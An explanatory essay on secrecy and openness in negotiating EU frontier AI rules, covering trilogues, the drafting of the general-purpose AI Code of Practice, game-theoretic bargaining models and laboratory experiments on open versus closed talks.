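# Secrecy and openness in the negotiation of frontier AI rules

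## How frontier AI rules are negotiated, and what is kept secret

Frontier AI is a common name for the most capable AI models of the day, which a small number of companies train at great expense. Governments have started to write binding rules for them. The European Union adopted the first comprehensive law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts duties on the suppliers ("providers") of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Providers have further duties if a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

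Politicians and officials agreed the text of the EU AI Act in trilogues, which are private meetings between the EU's three law-making institutions. Outside experts then wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the detail, after consulting companies and others, partly in sessions that only the companies could attend. Defenders of closed talks argue that people compromise more easily when nobody is watching. Critics answer that companies with money and contacts still get in or find out what is going on. Judging between these views first requires knowing who sees what, and when.

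### How a trilogue runs

An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, must then adopt it in identical words. The treaties provide for up to three formal readings, but in practice the two sides usually settle the text beforehand in meetings called trilogues. The treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal meetings in the 1990s. Del Monte (2025) counted 973 of them between 2019 and 2024 in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service. Parliament and Council completed 415 laws in that period, 118 of them without any trilogue, so the other 297 averaged about three each.

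The Council and the Parliament each first need a negotiating mandate, the position that their negotiators have authority to defend. In the Council, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts goes through the technical questions. The file then goes to Coreper, the committee of the governments' permanent representatives in Brussels, and either Coreper or the ministers approve the mandate. In the Parliament, a committee amends the proposal under the lead of one member, the rapporteur, while the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs. The committee votes on its report and on whether to open talks. A tenth of all members can force a vote of the full Parliament on that decision, but members challenged only 20 of the 187 committee mandates in 2019–2024 and overturned none.

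The bargaining takes place on several levels. Staff of the three institutions hold technical meetings to draft wording and settle the easier points. The rapporteur, the shadow rapporteurs and the Council's Presidency (the government that chairs the Council for six months) negotiate the rest in political trilogues. The Commission attends as a go-between, although one expert whom Del Monte cites thinks it often fights for its own draft. Bilateral contacts between Parliament and the Council supplement these meetings.

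The negotiators all work from a four-column document. The first three columns hold the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and the fourth holds the compromise text. In an invented row on safety testing, the Commission's column might be blank, the Parliament's might require tests by outside experts, and the Council's might let companies test their own models. The fourth column would stay empty until the Parliament and the Council agreed on wording. In slides for the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of public affairs professionals, a speaker from the EU Council called this table "supreme". The speaker also advised the audience to identify the "power broker", meaning the officials who chair the EU Council's working party and Coreper.

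When the Presidency needs more room to negotiate, it goes back to Coreper for a revised mandate, and the public learns little about what happened there. The Council of the EU's April *Summary Record* (2025) has an entry on a law against plastic pellet pollution, made up of a document number and one sentence recording that the committee "agreed on a revised mandate for the forthcoming trilogue". After a February 2024 trilogue on health data, the Council of the EU (2024) recorded only that the Presidency had "debriefed" the ambassadors. Neither entry shows what the governments had conceded.

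Once the negotiators have a provisional deal, the Parliament's committee takes a single vote on the whole text and sends it to the full Parliament. Members can still propose amendments there, but few succeed because any change would send the text back to the Council for renegotiation. The Council then adopts the same text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, followed these steps. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and negotiators reached a provisional deal nearly six months later, on 7 May 2026. The Parliament voted forty days after the deal, on 16 June, and the Council voted on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

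### What outsiders see of a trilogue

The Parliament publishes its starting position, or mandate, and the Council publishes its own unless Coreper objects. Coreper endorsed this approach in July 2020, and a Council of the EU note of 2025 restates it. This approach is fairly recent. The Council of the EU (2019) paper that listed which legislative documents should be public was marked LIMITE, the label for documents that appear in the Council's public register but are not open to the public when issued.

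Openness mostly stops once the talks begin. The scholarly article *Transparency and trilogues* points out that the four-column document is the only jointly written record of progress, and the institutions do not publish it during the talks. Anyone may request it, and the EU's General Court held in 2018 that the institutions need a specific reason to refuse, but requests take time. FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023) reports that the Parliament took 73 days to release a set of trilogue documents. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, asked the Council in January 2024 for the dates and agendas of the trilogues on packaging waste and received an answer nine days after the negotiators had reached a deal (*Transparency of the EU legislative process*, 2025).

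| Trilogue item | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's mandate | Everyone | From the committee or plenary vote |
| Council's first mandate | Everyone, unless Coreper objects | Once Coreper has agreed it |
| Council's revised mandates | Member governments; the public record often shows only that a revision took place | Before the next trilogue |
| Working text (four-column document) | Negotiators and their staff; the Parliament's committee through its own team; others on request | During the talks for those inside; for others, often after the deal |
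| Attendance | Parliament names its main negotiators; the three institutions publish no joint list | Early in the talks |
| Minutes | No uniform minutes exist; the Parliament's team reports to its committee, sometimes thinly | After each trilogue |
| Final text | Everyone | After the deal, then in the Official Journal |

### How the Code of Practice was to be written

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests they must run, how often, or what they must do about a bad result. It leaves those details to a code of practice under Article 56. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, is to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of such codes. It may invite providers and national authorities "to participate", while civil society organisations, academics, industry and independent experts "may support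 the process". This wording gives providers a stronger legal position than the groups in the supporting role, even before any lobbying.

Article 56 says little else about the drafting, so the AI Office designed the procedure. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) describes the plan. The AI Office picked independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 participants formed a plenary, which first met on 30 September 2024 and divided into four working groups. Three drafting rounds were to follow. In each, participants could comment at an online meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs would then revise the text. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round because the Code is mainly addressed to them.

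Participants commented on the Code but did not write it. According to *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a post on the legal blog MediaLaws, each working group had about 300 people, and only ten, chosen beforehand, could speak at a meeting. The others answered online polls, typed questions into a form or filled in a questionnaire. MediaLaws objects that civil society and academic participants had no equivalent of the workshops held for providers. The Commission would reply that only providers have to carry out the Code and that they know the technology best. Both points are true, but they don't settle how much weight the providers' views should have had in the text.

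Under the Act as first adopted, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, jointly judged whether a finished code covered the legal duties. The Commission could also approve the code by a formal act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed this power and gave the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the new assessment process reduces the member states' role from sharing the decision to advising on it.

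The Code's text is worth fighting over, even though signing is voluntary, because the duties behind it are binding. A provider that signs can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show some other adequate way of meeting the same duties, and can expect more requests for information. The Act reserves a "presumption of compliance" for companies that follow official European standards, so MediaLaws overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term. But no such standard for general-purpose models existed when the Code came out, so the Code became the main written account of what "assess and mitigate" requires. Companies also had a reason to take part in the drafting because, if it had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself.

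| Code of Practice item | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nobody issued one; Article 56 lists the topics that a code must cover | In force before the drafting began |
| Working texts | Everyone, for the three published drafts; the chairs and the AI Office, for versions in between | November and December 2024, March 2025 |
| Attendance | Everyone knows the chairs' names and the number of participants | From the start |
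| Minutes | The Commission promised "transparency into these discussions" for the provider workshops, without specifying a record | During the drafting |
| Chairs' own deliberations | The chairs and the AI Office; each chair signed a confidentiality declaration | Closed until July 2030, unless the AI Office agrees otherwise |
| Final text | Everyone | 10 July 2025 |

The Code's drafting was much more open about texts than a trilogue. Outsiders could read three drafts and object to each, whereas nobody outside the AI Act trilogues had an official running text. But the Code's drafting was not obviously more open about who had asked for what.

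### Three things that "transparency" can mean

People use the word "transparency" for several different arrangements. Process transparency means that outsiders can see the talks or the working texts during the bargaining, as they could if the institutions posted a four-column document online after every meeting. Contact transparency means that outsiders can see whom the negotiators met and what those people asked for. Transparency of reasons means that the negotiators publish why they chose the final text, without showing how each of them bargained.

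Regulators can publish the reasons for a decision without disclosing who argued for it. The Code contained no key performance indicators, and MediaLaws reports that the Commission, in its August 2025 assessment, explained that it accepted this because implementation was at an early stage and the companies differed in capacity. The assessment did not disclose who had argued for leaving the indicators out. A register of lobbying meetings would show who had lobbied the Commission, but not the reasons for its decision.

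Advocates on both sides often cite a study of one kind of transparency as evidence about another. A finding that cameras in a committee room make politicians more stubborn would be evidence against live process transparency. It would be weak evidence against publishing a list of the companies that a rapporteur met, since the list exposes no one's bargaining position, and weaker still against a written statement of reasons after the deal. Forms of transparency also differ in timing. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, proposed in 2016 that they publish calendars, agendas and opening positions early but accepted that the four-column documents could wait until the file had closed. Late release lets voters judge what their representatives did, but it doesn't give outsiders the chance to change the text that process transparency is meant to provide.

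### Two claims, put as predictions

The case for secrecy is partly that bargaining slows as more people take part, and partly that negotiators behave differently when the public is watching. The Council has argued that governments would find it hard to leave positions that the public had seen them take. If that is right, closed talks should produce agreement more often than open talks on comparable subjects, or agreements that serve both sides better by their own measure. Closed talks should also involve less posturing, which means taking a harder line than one wants to in order to look loyal to those watching. Evidence that open talks close just as many deals, with just as much movement from opening positions, would count against the claim. The General Court rejected the Council's argument in 2018, reasoning that people understand that opening proposals change, but nobody had measured for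 the case whether they do.

ClientEarth argues that secrecy makes it easy for governments to walk away from trilogue deals. It lists three recent deals that governments tried to reopen afterwards, including the 2035 ban on new petrol and diesel cars. Three cases chosen because they ran into trouble cannot show that secrecy was to blame. The Court itself observed that most trilogue deals pass largely without substantial amendment.

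The case against secrecy is that it favours insiders, meaning people or organisations outside the negotiating team who learn the state of the talks, or can speak to negotiators, before the public can. If it does, the text should move towards what insiders wanted during the closed stages, and move further than it does in open stages. Testing this requires the text before and after each stage, a record of what the insiders asked for, and a way to rule out other causes. For example, a government may have held a company's view before the company contacted it, or the company may have been right about a technical point. ClientEarth asserts that better-connected lobbies get trilogue information informally, which is plausible, but its briefing doesn't measure how much this changes the texts.

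Both predictions can come true in the same negotiation. Suppose, again as an invented case, that the Parliament gives up mandatory outside testing in exchange for stricter incident reporting. Secrecy made this deal possible, because neither side would have dared to propose it in public. Suppose also that a company heard about the swap the night before and sent over a narrow definition of "incident" that ended up in the text, while a safety charity learned of both from the press release. Secrecy then also shifted the text in the company's favour. Whether the deal is better than none depends on how much the narrow definition weakens the reporting requirement.

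Trilogues can leak, which is a harder problem for the evidence. The last big round of talks on the AI Act ran for 22 hours behind closed doors in December 2023, and by the time it paused, Reuters had already seen a document with the provisional terms for the most capable models (IAPP, 2023). Negotiators who expect such leaks may posture for the lobbies and governments that will read them, even though the general public sees nothing. Findings from negotiations that stay secret may therefore overstate how much secrecy helps bargaining in Brussels.

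## Formal models of bargaining with and without an audience

Economists and political scientists have studied secrecy in negotiations with game-theoretic models. A modeler specifies who is bargaining, what each person knows and what each one wants, then works out how they would behave if they pursued those aims sensibly. Modelers can show that a claim such as "audiences make negotiators stubborn" follows from reasonable assumptions, and can help readers find the assumption that matters most. Measuring how strong the effect is in real negotiations requires experiments and historical comparisons.

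### Why a watched negotiator holds out

In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage models both national and international talks. Negotiators bargain on behalf of constituents, who might be voters or a national government. The negotiators know more than their constituents about which deals are worth taking, but some are biased towards an outside interest, so constituents can't be sure whose side their negotiator is on. Constituents can watch the bargaining itself if the doors are open, but see only the result if they are closed.

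Suppose an honest negotiator gets the best offer available, but it is less than the constituents hoped for. Constituents who see the negotiator accept it can't tell whether the offer was good or the negotiator was working for someone else. Refusing looks loyal, so a negotiator who cares about reputation may refuse an offer that the constituents would want if they knew the facts. This posturing delays or prevents a deal. Negotiating in private removes the pressure to posture, but it also removes the check on negotiators who really are biased.

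Stasavage draws four hypotheses from the model about when each arrangement works better and who will prefer it. There, constituents gain from closed negotiations when they have good reason to trust their negotiators and when failure would be damaging, and from open ones when negotiators are likely to be biased. Honest and biased negotiators both have their own reasons to want privacy, so the public can learn little about a negotiator from a request for closed doors.

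Stasavage's evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and the more recent dispute about opening the meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers. Such disputes are good evidence of who wanted openness and what they feared, but weaker evidence that open talks fail more often, since the people arguing were mostly predicting what would happen.

### A worked example

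The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The other side offers a negotiator a sound compromise on safety testing. Accepting it now is worth 4 units more to the public than no deal. An honest negotiator values the deal as the public does, but also loses 15 units multiplied by any rise in the public's suspicion of bias.

The public's initial suspicion, the probability it assigns to the negotiator being biased, is 0.3. It expects every biased negotiator to accept a compromise, but only two in seven honest ones. If it sees the negotiator accept, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) raises its suspicion to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7) = 0.6. This rise of 0.3 lowers the negotiator's payoff by 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, which is more than the 4 gained from the deal, so an honest negotiator holds out.

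Posturing can also reinforce itself. With these payoffs every honest negotiator holds out, and once the public knows this, it will treat any acceptance as proof of bias. Suspicion then rises from 0.3 to 1, and the loss grows to 15 × 0.7 = 10.5. The opposite is also possible, because if the public expected honest negotiators to accept as readily as biased ones, it would learn nothing from an acceptance and nobody would need to posture.

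If the talks are closed and the public can't tell from the final text who gave way, an honest negotiator accepts the deal, and the public gains 4. A biased one agrees to a worse deal, and the public loses 10. If the chance of bias is *b*, the public's average result is 4(1 − *b*) − 10*b*, or 4 − 14*b*. If biased negotiators in open talks also hold out because they fear exposure, there is no deal and the result is 0. Closed talks are therefore better for the public only if *b* is below 4/14, or about 0.29. The public in this example puts the chance of bias at 0.3, so it would lose 0.2 on average from closed talks.

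The threshold depends on the stakes. If the public loses 20 from a sell-out instead of 10, closed talks are better for it only when the chance of bias is below 4/24, about 0.17. If the loss is 10 but open talks only delay the deal, so that the public still gets 2 from it, the threshold is 1/7, about 0.14. But if no deal would be a disaster, the 4 should be much larger and the public should accept more secrecy. People who agree about how trustworthy the AI Act's negotiators were could therefore still disagree about trilogues, because some think a weak safety rule is the worst outcome and others think having no rule is worse.

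In practice, closed negotiations leak. Suppose a biased negotiator gets a private reward worth 5 for selling out, and the public treats any leaked acceptance as proof of bias. Honest negotiators accept only if 4 is more than 10.5 times the chance of a leak, which means a chance below 38%. Biased negotiators have more to gain, so they keep selling out until the chance reaches 48%. Between 38% and 48%, only biased negotiators accept. If the public's initial suspicion is 0.2, this range is 33% to 42%.

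| Chance of a leak | Honest negotiator | Biased negotiator | Public's average result, 20% chance of bias | Public's average result, 30% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Accepts | Sells out | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% | Holds out | Sells out | −2 | −3 |
| 60% | Holds out | Holds out | 0 | 0 |
| 100% (open doors) | Holds out | Holds out | 0 | 0 |

In this example, talks that leak 40% of the time are worse for the public than either secret or open talks. This result assumes that the public can't tell a sound compromise from a sell-out. If the leaked text came with reasons that outside experts could check, exposure would hurt only biased negotiators, and honest ones could accept good offers without fear of a leak.

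### Negotiators who want to look skilled

Negotiators may also posture when nobody doubts their loyalty, if they worry about seeming incompetent. *Career Concerns of Bargainers* (Fingleton and Raith, 2005) models a seller and a buyer who each send an agent. Only some agents are good at finding out the other side's reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. Neither the seller nor the buyer knows the other's reservation price, or whether their own agent is skilled. The agents want to look skilled.

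Another invented example shows why an unskilled agent would gamble. A buyer will pay at most 100 or at most 60, with equal probability, and the seller's agent can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A skilled agent knows the buyer's limit and asks for it. An unskilled agent who asks for 60 always sells. One who asks for 100 sells half the time and brings in 50 on average, which is worse for the seller.

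Asking for 100 can still be better for an unskilled agent. Suppose half of all agents are skilled and all the unskilled ones ask for 60. Unskilled agents then make two out of three sales at 60, so a seller who sees such a sale thinks the agent has only a one-in-three chance of being skilled. An unskilled agent who asks for 100 will look certainly skilled half the time and certainly unskilled the other half, an average chance of one in two. So some unskilled agents start asking for 100. As more of them do, sellers treat a sale at 100 as weaker evidence of skill. If agents care only about their reputations, the share of unskilled agents asking for 100 settles at one in four. The unskilled agents in Fingleton and Raith's model also mix aggressive bids with soft ones.

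Fingleton and Raith find that agents always bargain more aggressively with open doors, even though a seller who sees every bid can also see a bluff fail. They also find that the outcome is less efficient. An earlier version of the work, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, traces the problem to low-skill agents. When the people they work for can see each move, these agents bargain in ways that make them look more skilled than they are, which makes delay or disagreement more likely. The people who hired them may therefore prefer closed doors.

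Fingleton and Raith's model supports part of the case for closed trilogues. A member of the European Parliament who is negotiating rules for testing AI models may well worry about looking incompetent, and Fingleton and Raith give a good reason to let that person work in private. But their agents serve no outside interests. Secrecy does little harm in the model because it leaves out the risk of capture, which critics of trilogues complain about, so the model can't settle whether secrecy is worth that risk.

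### When open doors help one side

In both of these models, an audience makes a negotiator tougher and leaves constituents worse off. Perry and Samuelson reached a different result in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (1994). In their model, two people bargain, and only one of them represents a constituency. With closed doors, the constituents vote on the final deal. With open doors, they can also end the talks earlier, after seeing offers made and rejected.

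In Perry and Samuelson's model, open negotiations let constituents see the other side reject an offer, which has two effects. Constituents learn something about the other side, perhaps that it is hard to satisfy, and this makes rejecting more attractive (the learning effect). They may also lose patience and walk out, which makes rejecting riskier (the termination effect). The termination effect is stronger, so the other side rejects fewer offers and the constituents' negotiator can ask for more.

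Suppose a company could accept an offer worth 3 to it today, or reject it and expect one worth 4 tomorrow. In private, it rejects today's offer. In public, if there is a 40% chance that constituents who see the rejection will end the talks and leave the company with nothing, rejecting is worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so it accepts.

In these models, negotiators are tougher when talks are open, but the models differ on whether this is harmful. Fingleton and Raith's agents bargain hard to impress their audience and lose deals. Perry and Samuelson's negotiator is tough because the other side has become more willing to give way. A researcher who finds that open talks produce harder opening demands therefore hasn't shown that openness does harm. The researcher also needs to know whether the deals failed and who did better out of them.

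The Perry and Samuelson model also suggests that the Council has a bargaining advantage over the European Parliament. The member governments follow the talks through Coreper and can refuse a revised mandate, while most members of the Parliament see little until there is a deal to vote on. If the model is right, the Presidency can credibly say that its governments will walk away, and the Parliament's negotiators can make only a weaker threat. This is an inference from the model, and a rapporteur who keeps the committee closely informed could remove much of the Council's advantage.

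The audience for a concession may also include people the negotiator bargains with elsewhere. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) builds on an older result by the economists Abreu and Gul, who showed that a bargainer gets better terms if the other side thinks the bargainer might never concede. In the new paper, one party conducts two negotiations at once and has a single reputation for toughness across both. If it concedes publicly in one, its opponent in the other learns that it can concede there too. The paper's examples include a firm negotiating with several unions.

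Companies that sell AI models deal with several governments at once. A company that publicly accepted outside testing in Brussels would find it harder to tell another government that such testing was unworkable. It might accept the testing in a private workshop if the concession stayed secret. Secrecy could therefore help the EU get a concession while making it harder for other governments to ask for the same one.

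### How openness can help lobbyists

Secrecy can let a biased negotiator sell out unseen, but the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues that openness is the bigger danger because it lets lobbyists check whether they are getting what they want. In *Democracy Thrives in Darkness* (2021), a chapter of *Secret Government*, he proposes that legislators vote by secret ballot, as citizens do. Citizens have a secret ballot partly so that nobody can buy their votes, and a review by the Independent Institute explains that the same logic applies to a legislature. A lobbyist who can't see how a legislator voted can't punish an unwelcome vote and has no reason to reward a favorable one.

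Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of Kogelmann's book, quotes his argument at length. No court will enforce a bargain between a lobbyist and a legislator, so they have to trust each other. Repeated dealings build that trust, but only if the lobbyist can see that the legislator delivered. If committee work and votes are secret, legislators can't prove they kept their promises, and a sensible lobbyist will stop paying. Studies that find money buys influence mostly find it in the drafting stage, in amendments and in which bills get priority, so Kogelmann wants private drafting sessions as well as secret votes. The reviewer adds that secrecy also weakens threats, because a lobbyist who can't see which legislators disobeyed doesn't know whom to attack at the next election.

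Kogelmann also argues that openness informs people unequally. Corn growers gain a lot from a corn subsidy, so they watch the legislature closely, while each taxpayer loses a dollar or two and doesn't bother. Since it is hard to make taxpayers care, Kogelmann prefers to use secrecy to keep the corn growers as uninformed as everyone else.

*The Dark Side of Sunlight* (D'Angelo and Ranalli, 2019) describes how opening up the US Congress helped lobbyists. Reforms in 1970 made it possible to record votes on amendments in the House of Representatives and opened committee drafting sessions to the public. Liberal members wanted the change partly so that friendly groups, such as trade unions, could attend and check on wavering members. Business groups soon did the same. The US Chamber of Commerce sent staff to committee meetings and organised letters and calls against members who went against its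 positions. The number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,445 in 1982. During the tax reform of 1985 and 1986, committee chairs closed meetings again to keep lobbyists out, and the resulting law removed $60 billion a year in tax loopholes.

The story fits the theory, but it doesn't show that openness caused the growth in lobbying. D'Angelo and Ranalli themselves mention other causes, including a business backlash against new environmental and consumer rules and a 1974 change that authorised political action committees. Their best case is a 2018 vote in the Florida Senate on suspending sales of AR-15-style rifles. The proposal passed on a voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, then failed when the senators held a recorded vote. That is suggestive because the same senators voted on the same proposal, but it is only one case, and they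 also had time to reconsider.

Felgenhauer and Grüner's *Committees and Special Interests* (2008) models committees whose members face outside influence, and finds that keeping information from interest groups may reduce the bias towards them. This holds even when the groups oppose each other, because their efforts don't cancel out. A working-paper version, Grüner and Felgenhauer's *Committees and special interests*, explains that a member of an open committee can gain from an insincere vote even when that vote doesn't change the result.

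In a simple case, five people vote on an amendment, and a lobbyist offers one of them a reward for supporting it. The other four vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against. If the votes are public, the lobbyist can pay for the vote itself. If only the result is public, the lobbyist can pay only when the amendment passes. The member's vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight. Voting for the amendment therefore adds three-eighths as much to the member's expected reward as it would if votes were public. In a committee of 25, the figure falls to about 16%.

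The same arithmetic makes the argument weaker for a trilogue, where a few people negotiate on each side and the rapporteur or the Presidency may decide a point almost alone. The final text is also public and very detailed, so a company that asked for a narrow definition of "incident" can check whether it got one, even if it never learns who argued for it. Kogelmann's secret ballot would hide what each of several hundred legislators did. Closing a trilogue hides much less from a lobbyist, because only two or three people could have been responsible for the result.

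Kogelmann's proposal also requires shutting lobbyists out. If a room is closed to the public but well-connected companies hear what happened, only they can check on the negotiators. In the next chapter, *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), Kogelmann defends private deliberation only if the participants are chosen carefully and there is some accountability to people outside. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, this means including a wide range of interests through proportional representation and having members publish their reasons afterwards. Kogelmann's cautionary example is the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where property-owning white men met in secret and could bargain away the interests of people who weren't there. The provider workshops for the Code of Practice fell short of the condition on participants because they included the companies but not civil society groups.

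### Secrecy hides the request as well as the vote

Even if Kogelmann is right about votes, critics of closed talks can still object that the public doesn't learn what lobbyists asked for. Li (2022), in *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision*, gives a reason to think this matters. In the model, a politician chooses between two policies, and the facts determine which is right. Competent politicians know the facts. The others rely on a lobbyist, who always wants the same policy and decides in advance how reliable to make the advice, for example by choosing what kind of study to commission. The public judges the politician's competence by which policy the politician picked and whether it was right.

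Suppose the lobbyist's policy is the right one 30% of the time. If the politician cares only about being right, the lobbyist does best by recommending the policy whenever it is right and in three-sevenths (43%) of the cases when it is wrong. A recommendation is then correct exactly half the time, which is just enough to make an uninformed politician follow it.

The lobbyist misleads less often if the politician cares about reputation and the public knows what the lobbyist wants. Competent politicians sometimes go against the lobbyist because they know better, so defying the lobbyist makes a politician look competent. The lobbyist has to give better advice to overcome the temptation to do so. If half of all politicians are competent, and a perfect reputation is worth as much to them as being right, the rate of misleading recommendations in Li's model falls from 43% to about 40%. It never falls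 below about 35% with these numbers, however much politicians care about their reputations, so the improvement is modest.

If the public doesn't know what the lobbyist wants, it may guess wrong. The politician can then look independent while doing what the lobbyist asked for, and the lobbyist can get away with worse advice. Li concludes that lobbyists should have to disclose the policies they want. Many countries, including the United States, require only their names and whom they lobbied. Those details aren't enough, because a company may oppose a regulation to save money or support it to keep out competitors. Li also finds that when the lobbyist's aims are already public, telling the public whether the decision turned out well can make the advice worse, because a politician then gets no credit for defying the lobbyist if the decision turns out badly.

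Li's model supports contact transparency if the disclosures cover requests as well as meetings. It doesn't support showing the public each move in the bargaining. Publishing requests is also compatible with Kogelmann's argument, since lobbyists learn nothing about a negotiator's loyalty from seeing their own requests made public. Legislators could keep their bargaining positions private and still publish what everyone had asked them for, so that outsiders could compare the requests with the final text.

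### Who is watching

The models give different answers mainly because they assume different audiences. In Stasavage's model, constituents pay attention and can punish a negotiator. D'Angelo and Ranalli think hardly anyone does. They cite a poll that found only 45% of Americans knew who Neil Gorsuch was two months after the Senate confirmed him to the Supreme Court. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy* adds that there is no evidence that citizens know more about Congress than they did before the 1970s reforms. Research on the US states is consistent with their view. Kirkland and Harden (2022), in *The Electoral Connection*, found that transparency laws don't improve the chances of candidates who challenge sitting legislators. Notre Dame News reported on Harden's work under the headline *Research shows government transparency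 benefits special interest groups not citizenry*.

In the worked example, if only a tenth of the public notices an acceptance, the loss of 10.5 shrinks to about 1. An honest negotiator then accepts the sound compromise even in open talks, but the biased negotiator, whose reward of 5 exceeds that loss, also goes ahead. In this case, openness neither prevents deals nor protects the public, and only the lobbyists who do watch benefit.

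Citizens don't have to watch for themselves, though, because a journalist, an opposition politician or a charity can read the documents and alert the public. A negotiator who expects this has reason to behave as if the public were watching. For AI rules, the likely readers of a published four-column document are the model companies, national governments, some charities and researchers, and a few specialist reporters. If the companies already know most of its contents, publication mainly helps the others catch up, but if the talks really are sealed, it would also give the companies a new way to check on the negotiators.

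## Controlled experiments on open and closed bargaining

Game theorists make assumptions about who is watching a negotiation, but experimenters can control it. They give some groups a private channel or an audience, withhold it from others, and compare what the groups do. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups, so the treatment is the likely cause of any large gap in their behavior. Most of these experiments involve students dividing small sums of money at computers, but one took place in a national parliament.

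### Private messages and who gets the money

In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* (2016), the economists Agranov and Tergiman tested whether bargainers would choose to talk openly, and what would happen if they had to. Participants who had to compete with each other used private channels to seek favours from whoever held power and settled matters in back-room deals, while those who didn't have to compete talked in public and divided the money more equally. When the experimenters required all talk in the competitive setting to be public, participants competed less and divided the money more equally.

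Two companion papers show how the competition works. In Agranov and Tergiman's *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (2014), 235 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, bargained in groups of five over 250 tokens, worth five dollars. The computer picked one member at random to propose a division, which passed if three of the five, including the proposer, voted for it. If it failed, the budget shrank by 20% and the computer picked a proposer again. Most students played 15 rounds, with new partners each time.

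If a proposal fails, 200 tokens remain, and each of the five members can expect a fifth of them, or 40, on average. A proposer who knows this can offer 40 to each of two members, give the other two nothing and keep 170 of the original 250. When students couldn't communicate, proposers kept much less, averaging 110 in the last five rounds, and thirty rounds of practice didn't lead them to keep more.

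Other groups could send messages before the proposal, either to the whole group or to chosen members. Their proposers kept 144 tokens. Members wrote to the proposer and named a price for their vote, sometimes as low as 40 tokens, and hardly anyone argued for fairness. In the last five rounds, at least one member named a price in 93% of conversations. Fewer than 10% of the messages about prices went to the whole group, so members were bidding against offers they mostly couldn't see.

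In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2018), Agranov and Tergiman had another 155 students play the same game, except that all five members had to agree. Proposers could no longer leave anyone out, so members had no reason to undercut each other. Members sent most of their messages to the whole group, arguing for equal shares, and the few private messages were mainly pleas for the sender's own share. Groups that could send messages kept 99% of the money, while groups that couldn't often failed to agree at the first vote and lost about 15% of it to delay.

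| Votes needed | Messages allowed | Proposer's share in theory (tokens) | Proposer's share in practice | Passed at the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | No | 170 | 110 on average | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | Yes | 170 | 144 on average | 85% |
| 5 of 5 | No | 90 | The largest share in over 85% of deals | 56% |
| 5 of 5 | Yes | 90 | Exactly equal to the others' in over 90% of deals | Over 93% |

Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, found the same skew under majority rule with different students and rules. Groups of three at Ohio State University divided $30, and a split needed two votes to pass. In the closed-door version, the proposer could exchange messages with each of the other two, who couldn't contact each other. Proposers got about 64% of the money, against 48% when nobody could talk. Voters contributed to this by asking for the other voter to get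 nothing, usually to leave more for themselves and the proposer. By the second round, they did so in 88% of conversations. In a second version, everyone could write to everyone, and the proposer's share rose somewhat less. Baranski and Kagel call this version "open door", but players could still send private messages, so it doesn't test talks that everyone can follow.

How much of this carries over to Brussels depends on the voting rule. Parliament and Council must both accept a trilogue deal, which is closer to the unanimity game, so private talks between their negotiators shouldn't lead them to compete by accepting less. Inside the Council, a qualified majority of governments is enough. A Presidency that needs a revised mandate can approach the governments that want the fewest concessions and leave out the rest, and those it approaches may settle for little because they can't see what others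 have asked for. These experiments therefore give more reason to worry about private channels within the Council than between the Council and Parliament.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, a 2020 survey of this research, describes a study by Merkel and Vanberg in which every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Groups that needed unanimity talked longer and failed to agree more often, especially when some members would get more than others if talks failed. A government that is content to have no rule on AI testing is in the same position as those members.

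In these experiments, "transparency" means that each bargainer can read what the others write. No outsider watches or has a stake or an opinion, so the experiments can't show whether negotiators posture for an outside audience. They bear on whether every member of a negotiating team, including the shadow rapporteurs and the smaller governments, should see the leaders' exchanges.

### Negotiators with constituents looking on

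In *Looking Tough*, the psychologists Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979) tested posturing more directly. They had people negotiate on behalf of a constituent, who watched the talks in some sessions. The watched negotiators behaved more contentiously, and the two sides' combined outcome was worse.

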